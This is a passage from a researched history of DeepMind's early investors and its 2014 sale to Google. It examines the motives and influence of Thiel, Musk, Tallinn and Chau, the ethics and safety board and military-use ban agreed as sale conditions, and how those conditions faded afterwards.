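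Thiel's decision makes more sense as a judgement about price. A contrarian investor profits by buying shares while other people undervalue the company. Once they change their minds, the shares are no longer a bargain, even if the company is doing better than ever. Someone who mainly wanted AGI to arrive sooner would have had good reason to keep investing as DeepMind's programs improved, so the decision suggests that by then Thiel cared more about the return than about speed.

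#### What profit needs

To make a profit, a fund needed someone to buy its shares at a higher price before it had to return its backers' money. Because DeepMind had no revenue, that buyer was likely to be a large technology company. Safety was relevant to profit only where an accident or a scandal might lower the price.

A sale also affects the four aims differently. It completes the investment for a shareholder who wants a profit. But investors who wanted to watch the company or have a voice in it lose their shares and board seats, and have to rely on personal friendships unless they negotiate a replacement. A sale also undoes displacement, because the buyer then owns all the shares, including those that worried investors had kept indifferent investors from owning.

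According to tianpan.co, DeepMind wanted Founders Fund to lead a $65 million series C, but Nosek called Hassabis and Suleyman to say that his partners no longer wanted to. The partners were uneasy about a company that had no plans to earn money and no date for finishing its work. The fund still invested $9.2 million, partly to preserve the relationship.

These details may not all be accurate. The blog calls Tallinn an adviser, although he was a director, and dates the fund's withdrawal to late 2013. The LessWrong review says Thiel lost interest in late 2012. The earlier date fits the share register better, because DeepMind made three of its four 2013 share issues between March and June.

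#### What Nosek wanted

Nosek's reasons are harder to establish, because the accounts describe what he did but don't include his own explanation. If he helped Musk look for money to keep DeepMind from being sold to Google, he was passing up the quickest profit. He may have thought that DeepMind would soon be worth far more than Google was offering, which would make him a more patient investor than his partners. Or he may have wanted the laboratory to stay independent for its own sake. There is no sign that fear of extinction led him to invest, so he doesn't count as a risk-motivated investor here.

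### Solina Chau

Chau, of Horizons Ventures, met Hassabis in 2012. According to tianpan.co, the two got on quickly, and she was more interested in the science than in a product schedule. DeepMind first offered her $2.5 million of shares in the series C. She wanted more, and after Founders Fund gave up its role as lead investor, she invested $13.6 million. If that figure is right, she supplied more than half of a round that closed at just over $25 million.

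Interest in the science is compatible with wanting a profit. An investor who follows the research can judge a company that has no sales, and may see its value before others do. Horizons was also investing the money of one man, Li Ka-shing, so it could probably wait longer for a return than a fund with many backers and a fixed life. Tallinn similarly told founders that he had no boss, although Chau did have Li to consider. Her behaviour is consistent with curiosity and an ordinary wish for profit, and nothing in the account suggests that she bought the shares because she thought AI was dangerous.

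Chau's experience also shows how hard it would have been to apply Tallinn's rule. While she was asking for more shares than DeepMind would sell her, a worried investor who bought some of them might have displaced someone else. After Founders Fund stepped back, the round raised less than half of its target, so another investor's money would most likely have added to DeepMind's funding. An investor who wanted to displace others without speeding up DeepMind had to know how much the others were still willing to invest, and that could change suddenly.

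## What influence the investors had before the sale

Tallinn sat on DeepMind's board for just over two years, and Musk owned about 3% of the shares and could call Hassabis directly. Neither could stop the founders from selling to Google. Founders Fund could have made a sale much harder, but it no longer wanted to lead the funding and stood to make a large profit. The investors affected DeepMind's future mainly by not supplying more money and by what Musk told Larry Page.

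### Tallinn's seat on the board

Companies House lists Tallinn as a director from 23 December 2011 to 24 January 2014. When he joined, David Gammon, who had become a director on the same day as Nosek, left the board, and Legg and Suleyman became directors for the first time.

| Period | Founders on the board | Other directors |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February to 23 December 2011 | Hassabis | Nosek, Gammon |
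| 23 December 2011 to 11 June 2013 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman | Nosek, Tallinn |
| 11 June 2013 to 24 January 2014 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman | Nosek, Tallinn, Swanson |

Pulse quotes a DeepMind spokesperson as saying that "the founders always held a board majority". Founders made up a majority of the directors only in the middle period. At first Hassabis was the only founder among three directors, and after Swanson joined, the founders had three of six seats. The spokesperson may have been counting votes, since a company's articles (its internal rules) can give some directors extra votes or let the chair break a tie. The founders may also have chosen Gammon themselves.

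Whether the founders had more votes matters most for the seven months before the sale. If they did, Nosek, Tallinn and Swanson could all have objected to Google and still been outvoted. Fortune (2025) reports a similar warning from a critic of the structure of Thinking Machines Lab, a newer AI company, that when one founder can win every board vote, the other directors effectively have no say on when to sell. If the votes at DeepMind were even, the three could have blocked a board decision only by acting together, and there is no sign that they did.

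British companies keep their board minutes private, so what Tallinn said in meetings is unknown. He has said more about his friendship with Hassabis than about his work on the board. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said that they eventually became friends and that he still catches up with Hassabis on about every second visit to London. He also said that being a DeepMind investor and board member made it easier to get into other AI companies, so the position gave him some influence outside DeepMind.

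He was well placed to introduce safety researchers to DeepMind, because he was a large donor to Yudkowsky's institute and was using his reputation to get its arguments heard. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he persuaded the philosopher Huw Price this way, and the two founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk together. He may well have introduced researchers to DeepMind, but no known account from those years describes him doing so. DeepMind also had less need of a go-between than most companies, because Legg had known people at Yudkowsky's institute since before he co-founded DeepMind.

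### What a director and a small shareholder could do

As a director, Tallinn could vote and put objections on the record. The Companies Act 2006 also required him, like any director, to use independent judgement and avoid conflicts of interest. Under section 172, directors must act in the way they think most likely to make the company succeed for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. In doing so, they must consider six matters, including a decision's long-term consequences and its effect on the community and the environment.

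DeepMind's directors still have this duty under Google's ownership. *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, DeepMind's statement for the 2024 financial year, reports that the directors acted in good faith to promote the company's long-term success and considered the six matters.

Tallinn could therefore argue in the boardroom for slower or more careful work, and point out that a catastrophe would ruin the shareholders along with everyone else. But he could not sacrifice the company's interests whenever he thought humanity would benefit. He also owed the company confidentiality. If he had learned that a program was close to something dangerous, he could have raised it with the other directors, but he could not simply have told Yudkowsky or a newspaper.

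Shareholders have separate powers, which depend on how much they own. These are the main thresholds in the Act, assuming that every share carries one vote:

| Part of the votes | What the holders can do |
|---|---|
| 5% | Make the directors call a shareholders' meeting |
| More than 25% | Block a special resolution, such as a change to the articles |
| More than 50% | Pass an ordinary resolution, such as one to remove a director |
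| 75% | Pass a special resolution |

Musk and Tallinn's fund together held about 4%, less than the 5% they needed to call a meeting to discuss the sale. Founders Fund held 27.4%, enough to block a change to the articles on its own.

A buyer can also take over a company without a shareholder vote, by buying the shares from each holder. One holder's refusal does not prevent the others from selling. Once a bidder has bought 90% of the shares it bid for, the Act lets it force the remaining holders to sell on the same terms. Start-ups' articles often contain a "drag-along" clause, which lets a smaller majority, such as 60% or 75%, force everyone else to sell. A holder of 1% cannot stop the others from reaching any of these thresholds.

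A minority shareholder can ask a court to protect them from unfair treatment. But it would be hard to argue that an offer was unfair if everyone got the same price, and a judge would not decide whether Google was a safe owner for AGI.

Founders Fund held enough shares to keep Google below 90% of the shares, although a drag-along clause might have overridden its refusal. No other known outside investor could have held up the sale alone. Companies House lists a change to share rights in December 2013 and several sets of resolutions between then and the end of January. Such a change normally needs the consent of three-quarters of the shareholders affected, so the larger holders were probably cooperating by then. Musk's and Tallinn's votes would have made little difference.

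### How Google heard about DeepMind

Musk's shares gave him the right to see little more than DeepMind's accounts, so he must have learned about the research mainly from conversation.

According to Isaacson's biography, Musk told Page some of what he knew about DeepMind, and Page approached Hassabis at Musk's birthday party in June 2013. In Mallaby's version, Musk was boasting about his stake. Musk was a shareholder but not a director, so he had no general duty to keep quiet about the company unless he had signed an agreement to do so. Tallinn had a right to far more information than Musk but was much less free to share it.

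Fortune (2023), drawing on Isaacson, reports that Musk and Page fought at a 2013 birthday celebration for Musk over whether AI could replace humans. In Readly's *The control key* (2023), an extract from Isaacson's work, Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence and even consciousness, since that would be the next stage of evolution. Musk answers that human consciousness is precious and should not be lost. Page accuses him of favouring his own species, and Musk agrees that he does.

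This account seems to come largely from Musk, who had fallen out with Page by the time he talked to Isaacson. Page might remember a more careful argument. But if the account is roughly right, Musk had helped Page, whom he thought indifferent to human survival, find DeepMind, the company Musk was watching for signs of danger.

Google might have found DeepMind without Musk. Hinton, who owned a few DeepMind shares, began working for Google in 2013. Facebook was also interested in buying the company, so news of it had spread among large technology firms. DeepMind was short of money and had its own reasons to look for a rich owner. Musk probably led Google to approach Hassabis earlier than it otherwise would have, and through its chief executive, who could approve a large purchase. This contributed to the sale, even if DeepMind was already likely to be sold to some large technology company.

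### The money that did not come

DeepMind's need for further funding gave its investors more power than their votes did. A company without revenue needs another funding round every year or two, and new investors look first at whether its existing backers are investing again. If those backers decline, new investors wonder what is wrong.

Founders Fund used this power, perhaps without meaning to, when it refused to lead the series C, which then fell about $40 million short of its target. Hassabis disliked spending time on fundraising, and the shortfall meant he would soon have to raise money again, whereas joining Google would end the need to. No investor is known to have ordered DeepMind to sell, but the refusal made selling much more attractive.

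Musk and Tallinn could have backed a case for independence with their own money. Musk could have filled the funding gap, though most of his wealth was tied up in Tesla and SpaceX. An investment that large would have been far outside Tallinn's usual practice. Semafor reports that by 2023 he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, an average of around $1 million each.

A larger investment would also have conflicted with the rule that Tallinn later described, of staying small so as not to speed a company up. The drawback of this rule is that the company then looks for someone else to fund faster research, which in DeepMind's case was Google.

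Even a full series C might have delayed the sale only briefly. Pulse reports that DeepMind lost £54.3 million in 2015, of which £44.3 million went on payroll and related costs. The total loss was roughly $83 million at the 2015 exchange rate, so $65 million would have covered about nine months of such losses. An independent DeepMind would have hired more slowly, since Google's money had paid for growth from fewer than 100 people to over 500. But it would have needed several more rounds to keep up with Google's own researchers, and an investor would have had to lead each one.

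### Musk's attempt to stop the sale

According to Isaacson, Musk learned at the end of 2013 that Google was planning to buy DeepMind. In Fortune's summary, he approached Hassabis "shortly after" the birthday quarrel, which makes his response sound quicker than it was. If Page approached Hassabis in June, Musk took about half a year to find out how far things had gone, even though he had bought shares to monitor the company.

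Musk then tried to arrange an alternative to the Google sale with Nosek, a friend who had also been at PayPal. On the Skype call where he warned Hassabis against Page, Musk reportedly proposed that Tesla or SpaceX absorb DeepMind.

As a director, Nosek could look for a better offer, but he had to disclose any conflicting interest and judge the offers by what was good for the company. Nothing suggests that he broke these rules. But he could not promise the support of Founders Fund, because his partners had already declined to lead DeepMind's last round.

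The plan had other weaknesses, including a lack of money. Tesla had about $850 million in cash at the end of 2013, according to its accounts, and needed it to build cars. Google had nearly $59 billion in cash and securities. Tesla could have paid in shares, but its directors would have had to explain to shareholders why a car company should buy a laboratory with no revenue. SpaceX would have had a similar problem with its investors.

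DeepMind also needed computers. Its programs learned by playing games repeatedly, and larger experiments would take far more processing power than a start-up could afford. Google already ran some of the largest data centres in the world. Hassabis seems to have chosen it mainly because he believed its promise of computing power. Musk could only offer to raise money for machines, so Hassabis would still have depended on fundraising.

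Musk's offer was a poor protection against one man controlling AI, because it would have replaced Page with Musk. Founders who shared Musk's fear of concentrated power had no clear reason to prefer him, especially as Google was willing to accept conditions on how it used the technology.

Musk came late as well, with about 3% of the votes and no way to make anyone wait for him. The founders seem to have made the choice largely themselves. Mallaby's biography has Facebook offering more money than Google and Hassabis turning it down, because he thought Mark Zuckerberg did not see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Investors who controlled the sale and wanted the best return would have pressed him hard to take the higher offer. (Some of the extra may have been pay for the founders, in which case the other shareholders had less to complain about.)

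### Suleyman's complaint

Suleyman later said that DeepMind's billionaire backers "didn't really have our backs". The funding history gives this claim considerable support, although he had a reason to remember it this way. He helped negotiate the sale to Google, and the sale looks better if the founders had nowhere else to go.

The complaint best fits Thiel's Founders Fund, the largest shareholder, which refused to lead a round when DeepMind most needed it to, although it did put in some money. The complaint doesn't fit Horizons Ventures well, because Chau invested far more than DeepMind first asked her for.

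Musk is harder to judge. He tried at short notice to stop Google from buying DeepMind, but he wanted to own it in return. He had not filled the gap in the series C, when a smaller sum might have kept the company independent. To Suleyman, he could easily have looked like a backer who took an interest only when a rival did.

Tallinn may not have been among the people Suleyman had in mind. He says he promises to take the founders' side in an argument, and there is no sign that he failed to do so at DeepMind. But that kind of support could not cover salaries, and his fund's stake was too small to change the company's finances.

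The remark is about money and loyalty, not about whether the investors made the founders more careful. The order of events suggests that they did not, since Legg was warning about AI in public more than two years before Tallinn joined the board. Musk had even less to teach the founders, because much of his worry came from Hassabis.

Tallinn could still have helped keep DeepMind's attention on AI risk. A founder who is worried about AI in 2009 may think about it less in 2013, when there are engineers to hire and buyers to impress. That is less likely if a director raises it at every meeting, and Legg would have had an ally who was not an employee. This kind of influence is plausible but leaves little evidence. Stronger evidence would be a decision that an investor changed, such as a delayed experiment, a result that DeepMind kept secret or an early post for a safety researcher, but no known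 account of the years before the sale credits an investor with one.

Tallinn's formal role ended on 24 January 2014, when all six directors resigned, including the three founders. Google confirmed the purchase two days later. The new directors were two lawyers and a corporate director based in Dublin, and one of the lawyers gave Google's California headquarters as his address.

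## The conditions of the sale to Google

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google on three main conditions. Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board (some accounts call it an ethics board or a safety board) to oversee the powerful AI that DeepMind hoped to build. It also agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and to let the company stay in London. The founders asked for these terms themselves, and Suleyman pushed hardest for the board. There is no known evidence that Tallinn, Musk or any other investor refused to sell without these terms.

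Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) gives the fullest account of the negotiation. He talked to Hassabis for more than 30 hours and also used Suleyman as a source, who had since fallen out with Hassabis. If the two agree on a point, it is more credible because neither has much reason to protect the other. But both look better in a story where they put safety ahead of money, and they were recalling talks from about a decade earlier.

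### Why Hassabis gave up on independence

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would remain independent, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews. He believed independence was the best way to keep the technology from becoming dangerous.

An auction in 2012 helped change his mind. Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto had trained a neural network to recognise objects in photographs, and its accuracy surprised other scientists. They decided to sell themselves as a group to the highest bidder. DeepMind took part but dropped out early, while Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu kept raising their offers. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, while bids were still rising, because the three wanted to work for Google.

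That came to almost $15 million a person. A company willing to pay that much could hire away DeepMind's best researchers one by one, and DeepMind couldn't match the offers. Staying independent would then have protected very little, because the people who knew how to build the technology would have been working for Google or Facebook anyway.

Hodson thinks Hassabis had more choice than this. DeepMind had cash, and Hassabis had outlined a plan to fund its research by designing games. But a company that can pay its current staff may still lose them when a rival offers several times as much. Hassabis had also already started a games business and closed it.

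Sources disagree about when the bidding began. Metz and colleagues write that Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind by the end of 2012. A news report preserved by News Sniffer, a website that records changes to articles, cites Forbes as saying that Facebook's failed attempt took place in December 2012. Mallaby puts the main negotiation in the autumn of 2013. ETCentric's *Deep Learning*, published when the sale became public in January 2014, supports him. It quotes the technology news site The Information as reporting that Facebook had been in serious talks with DeepMind "late last year", meaning late 2013.

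The price of DeepMind's shares also suggests that the firm offers, at least, came in 2013. Musk seems to have paid about $9.90 a share that year, a quarter of what Google paid in January 2014. DeepMind is unlikely to have sold new shares so cheaply, or had such trouble filling its series C, if Google had already offered $650 million. Both companies may have shown interest in 2012 and made serious bids a year later. The Forbes date could also be wrong by exactly one year.

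### The talks in autumn 2013

Don Harrison negotiated for Google, whose finance chief was Patrick Pichette. Larry Page, who had seen DeepMind's program play Atari games, was also closely involved. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) quotes sources of the news site Re/code as saying that Page led the deal himself. In an interview with Fortune, Hassabis recalled telling Page that DeepMind might turn out to be Google's most important acquisition.

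The opening talks dealt with DeepMind's research budget and with safety, which were linked. A laboratory without revenue depends on its owner for salaries and computers, so an owner who has promised to respect the laboratory's decisions can still cut a team's budget after a decision it dislikes. With a generous budget but no say over safety, the founders would have been building AGI faster for somebody else to use.

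#### Bargaining with the backers' names

To insist on unusual terms, DeepMind needed Google to believe that it might walk away. Its position was weak, because Founders Fund had refused to lead its last funding round. But Suleyman used the names of its shareholders, who included Thiel, Musk and Li Ka-shing's investment firm, to bargain with Google. Anyone reading the list of shareholders would have assumed that DeepMind could raise more money whenever it liked. Suleyman later complained that the backers had not really supported the company, so he himself doubted that DeepMind was as strong as the list made it look.

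#### Facebook's offer

DeepMind could also have sold to Facebook. According to Metz and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money than Google did but would not agree to the ethics and safety board or the ban on military use. Facebook showed little interest in who should govern AGI.

Hassabis also chose Google because he doubted that Zuckerberg put AI first and because Google promised him computing power. The LessWrong review of Mallaby's book treats the computing power as the main reason. Two months after Google bought DeepMind, Facebook agreed to buy the virtual-reality company Oculus for $2 billion, which is consistent with his doubt about Zuckerberg.

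The conditions may have ruled Facebook out, and Google's computers and Page's enthusiasm may have made its offer attractive. But if computing power mattered most, Hassabis might have chosen Google even if Zuckerberg had accepted every condition. Facebook's refusal would then be weaker evidence of how much the founders would have given up for safety.

Metz and colleagues describe the extra money from Facebook as a payout to the founders, in which case the founders alone gave it up. If Facebook was offering a higher price for the whole company, every shareholder gave up money for the conditions, whether or not they had asked for them. Each additional $100 million would have brought the founders about $31 million, Founders Fund $27 million, Musk $3 million and Tallinn's fund $1 million.

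#### Inspecting the code

Before Google settled the deal, its engineers inspected DeepMind's code. The Atari program was impressive, but Google couldn't tell from a demonstration whether it worked for the reasons its makers gave, or whether it would run on thousands of machines. The code would show how well DeepMind's people worked, which was especially important because DeepMind had no products to examine.

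An inspection is risky for the seller because, if the sale falls through, a competitor's engineers will still remember the good ideas they read. DeepMind had already described the Atari method in a paper in December 2013, but the code would still have revealed many practical details that a short paper leaves out.

#### Pricing the staff

DeepMind had no profits or sales, which buyers often use to value a company, so the two sides worked from a price per engineer. Afflictor's *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority* reproduces a report by Jason Inofuentes of Ars Technica, who put the staff at 50 to 75 people, including 30 with doctorates in deep learning (AI that uses many-layered neural networks). The table applies those numbers to the two purchases.

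| Purchase | People counted | Price per person |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton and his students, $44 million | 3 | $14.7 million |
| DeepMind, $650 million | 75 employees | $8.7 million |
| DeepMind, $650 million | 50 employees | $13 million |
| DeepMind, $650 million | 30 with doctorates in deep learning | $21.7 million |

By this measure, DeepMind's price was high but comparable to what Google had paid for Hinton's group. The comparison is rough because the $650 million also bought the company's software, and Hinton was far better known than most of DeepMind's researchers. Still, Re/code's sources called the sale largely a purchase of talent, and these figures are consistent with that.

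Pricing the company this way also helped the founders bargain over safety. Google was about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on people who could resign. If the founders left because Google had rejected their conditions, many other employees might follow, leaving Google with little besides an office and some code.

The deal closed in late January 2014.

### What Google agreed to

Neither company has published the text of the conditions. The wording matters because it would determine whether a board controlled the technology or only gave advice about it.

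#### The ethics and safety board

Hodson's 2019 article gives the most detailed report of the terms. A person familiar with the transaction told him that in the year before the acquisition, Google and DeepMind had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior barristers in London. The agreement put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist, under the control of the board, and it prevented Google from taking over DeepMind's intellectual property on its own authority. The same person said this gave DeepMind solid legal backing. A second source, close to both companies, said that all three founders sat on the board.

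DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions about the agreement. It told him only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

This account of the terms rests on one anonymous source, who may have wanted DeepMind to look well protected. But it includes specific details, such as the contract's title, its date and the barristers, and DeepMind did not deny them. Metz and colleagues also report that the founders insisted on a board to oversee AGI technology, though some of the same people may have talked to both publications. The contract very probably existed, but it is much less certain that it gave DeepMind solid legal backing, because Google could dispute the contract at several points.

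Suppose DeepMind builds a very capable system, Google wants to use it in its search engine, and the board says no. Google could reply that the system is not AGI, so the board has no authority over it. Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI, so the companies would need to agree on a definition or give someone the power to decide. If the agreement covers only finished AGI, it also leaves Google free to use every system DeepMind builds before then.

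If Google accepted that the system was AGI and went ahead anyway, somebody would have to take the company to court. DeepMind could hardly do so, because Google owned all of its shares after the sale and could replace its directors. The new directors could then drop the case or agree to change the contract. The founders could sue if they had signed the agreement personally or if it gave them rights of their own. They would need an injunction, a court order to stop, because money would be little use to people who thought the system was dangerous.

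The founders also had a more practical way to resist Google, which was to threaten to leave. Hodson argues that Hassabis held considerable power over Google as long as DeepMind's researchers stayed loyal to him, because Google would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. Such a threat doesn't depend on the definition of AGI, but it works only while the staff are hard to replace and would follow him.

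The accounts also differ on how independent the board was meant to be. Metz and colleagues call it an "independent board of technologists and ethicists". A 2014 MIT Technology Review profile, quoted by 9to5Google, describes Hassabis as setting it up "inside Google" to consider the possible downsides of advanced AI. The plan was for the founders to sit alongside outsiders. The founders became Google employees when the sale went through, so the board's independence from Google would depend on who appointed the outsiders and how many votes they had. None of these accounts gives the number of votes.

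A board like this could also be independent of Google but not of DeepMind, because the founders would be judging the safety of their own work. They knew more about it than any outsider, but they also had the strongest reasons to want it finished.

#### The ban on military use

The founders also demanded, according to Metz and colleagues, that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, an interview for Time magazine, Perrigo (2025) told Hassabis that he had signed a contract with this ban when Google bought the company. Hassabis did not dispute it. Perrigo was asking whether he had compromised his principles, so Hassabis had good reason to correct the claim if no such contract existed. This is good evidence that the ban was a written commitment, but we can't infer its wording from the exchange.

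The ban's scope would depend on its wording. It applied to DeepMind's technology, so the rest of Google could still work with armed forces. After the sale, DeepMind's and Google's engineers would share ideas and code, making it harder to tell which technology was DeepMind's. DeepMind also published much of its research, and no contract with Google could stop an army from reading it. The word "military" also needs a definition, since armed forces use software for medical care and payroll as well as for weapons.

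Google gave up little by agreeing to the ban in 2014. In December 2013 it had bought Boston Dynamics, a robot maker with Pentagon funding, but it said it would honour only the existing military contracts and did not plan to become a military contractor itself.

#### London and separate management

Hassabis had kept DeepMind in London when Thiel wanted it in California, and he insisted on London again when selling to Google. Millicosm, citing Mallaby's book, reports that the conditions of the sale included staying in London and a degree of independence. Hodson writes that DeepMind was to operate as a separate entity, using Google's money and computers without losing control.

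It is unclear whether these two promises were in a contract. The promise about London was the easiest to check, since anybody could see where the office was. It also had some bearing on safety, because researchers thousands of miles from Google's headquarters would spend less time with its product managers and more with Hassabis, which would help him keep their loyalty. The promise of separate management was much vaguer. Google could leave DeepMind's name and office alone and still decide what its researchers worked on.

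| Condition | Evidence that it was contractual | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety board | An anonymous source told Hodson about a signed agreement | None |
| No military use | Perrigo put the contract to Hassabis, who did not dispute it | None |
| Staying in London | Millicosm calls it a condition, without describing a contract | None |
| Separate management | Hodson describes it as part of the deal | None |

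### Who asked for the conditions

The reports from January 2014 attribute the demand for the board to DeepMind as a company. Inofuentes, in a report reproduced by Afflictor, wrote that DeepMind had reportedly insisted on the board before it would reach a deal. This leaves open who was behind the demand, because DeepMind's leadership included Tallinn and two other outside directors. In later accounts, Metz and colleagues attribute the demand to Hassabis and his co-founders, and the LessWrong review says that Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for the board.

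The founders had their own reasons to ask for the board. Legg had been warning about extinction since before the company existed, and the board resembled the parent organisation he had once proposed to oversee AGI teams. Suleyman worried more about society and how people would use powerful technology. He told Metz and colleagues that the goal was "to mitigate the downsides", not to pause development. The board suited both men because it would control how the technology was used while letting the work continue.

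Of the investors, Tallinn had the clearest motive to demand safety terms. As a director, he could have argued for them in meetings, and he may well have done so, but his fund's 1% stake gave him no way to hold up the sale. He has also had good reason to claim credit for a safety board at Google, because critics have often asked him what his investments in AI companies achieved. In his known interviews about DeepMind, however, he talks about having a voice and displacing other investors, and does not claim to have secured the board. His duty of confidentiality might explain some of that silence, though other people have talked about the deal.

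Musk wanted to stop Google from buying DeepMind because he didn't want Page to control the technology. Conditions on the sale would not have resolved that objection. He was trying to buy the company himself while the founders negotiated, and no account describes him offering to drop his opposition in return for a stronger board.

Founders Fund was the only known outside investor with enough shares that Google would have had to take its demands seriously. But Thiel wanted AGI sooner, and Nosek was working with Musk on the rival bid. Millicosm reports that some investors questioned the sale, but they may have thought the price was too low or that the company might be worth far more in a few years. No public letter, meeting minutes or participant's recollection shows that any of them asked for safety terms.

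Suleyman could bargain harder because DeepMind's investors were rich and famous, and that may have helped him get the board. But their names helped him because of their wealth. Thiel and Li had not invested out of fear of AI, yet their names were as useful as Musk's, and Tallinn had much less money than any of the three. Equally wealthy backers who had never thought about extinction would have been just as useful to Suleyman in the negotiations.

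### Why Google agreed

The purchase cost Google about 1% of its cash and securities. The conditions cost nothing at signing, whereas a bidding war with Facebook, which was offering more money, could have added hundreds of millions of dollars to the price. For Pichette, accepting a board was a cheap way to win the deal.

The board's control over AGI would affect Google only later, if at all. Even Legg, who expected AGI much sooner than most researchers did, had put the chance of human-level AI by 2018 at only 10%. On that estimate, Google would probably have several years of DeepMind's work before the board's control mattered. An executive who thought AGI was a fantasy could have signed with even less hesitation, expecting that the board would never have anything to control.

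For the same reason, Google's agreement is weak evidence that it shared the founders' worries. A buyer who doesn't believe in AGI gives up nothing by accepting outside control over it, while one who takes AGI seriously gives up a great deal. Page did take AI seriously, but according to Musk he was relaxed about machines surpassing people.

A negotiator in Harrison's position would normally resist such a board. A buyer expects to control what it has paid for, and this agreement could give outsiders a veto over what might become Google's most valuable technology. Google's shareholders might ask why its managers had accepted that, and other start-ups might ask for the same terms. Google accepted because it wanted these particular people and could not be sure of keeping them without the board.

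### How the news came out

Re/code broke the story of the sale on 26 January 2014, and Google confirmed it. The Information then reported a higher price and Facebook's interest in DeepMind. It also reported that there would be a board, which DeepMind had pushed for, to "devise rules for how Google can and can't use the technology".

Descriptions of the board's powers changed as other outlets repeated the news. In the version that Afflictor reproduces, the board would have authority over how Google was allowed "to implement artificial intelligence research", which could mean all of Google's AI and not only DeepMind's. The report preserved by News Sniffer gives the board a vaguer purpose, to make sure that the technology "is not abused". These differences probably come from journalists rewording one another, since none of them had the contract. The reports did not indicate that control over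 AGI was the central point, so readers could assume the board would deal with privacy or robot accidents.

*Google DeepMind society too must ask more ethical questions* (2014), posted on a Harvard University blog two days after the announcement, called the ethics board good news and said that society should "take the hint" and start thinking harder about the law and ethics of AI. Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind* quotes the view of Patrick Lin, who directed an ethics research group at California Polytechnic State University, that an ethics board should "merely raise the potential issues" that software designers might miss. This advisory role is far less than the founders had asked for.

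A machine-learning researcher told Re/code that the board smacked of "self-aggrandizement" and that AI was still nowhere near the point where its ethics would matter. The first complaint has some merit, because a start-up that says its technology could threaten humanity is also saying that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, which could raise the company's price. But Legg had been giving the same warning since before DeepMind was founded. If the reports about Facebook are right, the founders also turned down a larger payout from a buyer that would not accept their terms, which they would not have done if they were only using the danger to drive up the price.

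Readers who already worried about AI risk argued over the word "pushed". One took it to mean that Google had needed persuading and was not taking the danger seriously enough. Another thought this read too much into one verb and saw Google's willingness to accept the board as a good sign. A third expected the board to spend its time on privacy and everyday safety problems rather than the risk of AI killing everybody.

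Within days, Re/code also reported that DeepMind would work directly with Google's search team, under the senior engineer Jeff Dean. This was hard to reconcile with the expectation that DeepMind would run itself.

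## What became of the conditions after 2014

DeepMind still has its headquarters in London, but little is left of the other conditions of the sale. The ethics and safety board seems to have met only once. Google refused a plan for a more independent board and later merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the American military use Gemini, the AI model that DeepMind builds, for any lawful purpose. Google never announced that it was dropping the original terms, and nobody is known to have sued over them.

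### The unnamed board

For years DeepMind would not name the members of the ethics and safety board. In a January 2017 article, reproduced in the blog post *Deep Mind* (2018), The Guardian complained that the company also would not reveal what the board discussed or confirm that it had officially met. The newspaper had asked DeepMind and Google several times since the sale and had received only one answer on the record.

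Hassabis gave that answer in January 2016, at a press conference about AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. He said the company had convened the board and it was "progressing very well". He called it an internal board, meant for the time being to teach its members about the issues, and said nothing major enough to announce had come up. Suleyman said he wanted to make the members' names public, but Nature World News (2016) reported in December that he was still not giving them.

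There are good reasons to keep such a list private. Members who discuss unreleased research have to keep it confidential, and outsiders can't put pressure on people they can't identify. Google faced such pressure in 2019 after it named the members of a new company-wide advisory council on AI. Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* that the council was meant to have eight members and meet four times that year, but Google cancelled it after little more than a week because of controversy over several members.

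A secret board can stop working without anyone outside noticing. The board had probably already held its last meeting when Hassabis told reporters that it was progressing very well.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The board first met on 14 August 2015, more than 18 months after the sale. Metz and colleagues, citing three sources familiar with the meeting, write that it took place in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Google sent its co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. The outside guests included Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk.

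DeepMind's founders told the board that they were pushing ahead but knew the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", in which he warned that AI could cause an explosion of disinformation and replace huge numbers of jobs, and that the public would blame Google for the lost jobs. He thought Google would have to share its wealth with people who could no longer find work, through a universal basic income. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it removed.

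The meeting produced no known decision, and it is hard to see what the board could have decided. According to Hodson's source, its authority covered AGI, which did not exist. Suleyman spoke about unemployment and the distribution of wealth, which a board set up to control a technology had no power to settle. Those present also disagreed about whether there was a problem at all, and the ones who saw none ran DeepMind's parent company.

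Personal relations made agreement less likely. Metz and colleagues describe a quarrel between Musk and Page at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, much like one Isaacson dates to 2013, and write that the two stopped speaking soon after. There may have been two quarrels, or one of the dates may be wrong. If the later date is right, Musk, the board's host, and Page, the head of Google, had fallen out over the danger of AI only weeks before they met to oversee it. According to Isaacson's biography, Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, recalled that Musk left with a very low opinion of the board, believing that Google's executives would never do anything to limit their own power.

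Musk had no formal power over DeepMind by then, because Google had bought his shares along with everyone else's. He could only advise, and even that became difficult within four months, when he helped found OpenAI, a rival laboratory, in December 2015. A member of DeepMind's board would expect to hear about its research progress and plans, and someone funding a competitor could use that information, even unintentionally. Hoffman had a similar conflict because he also gave money to OpenAI.

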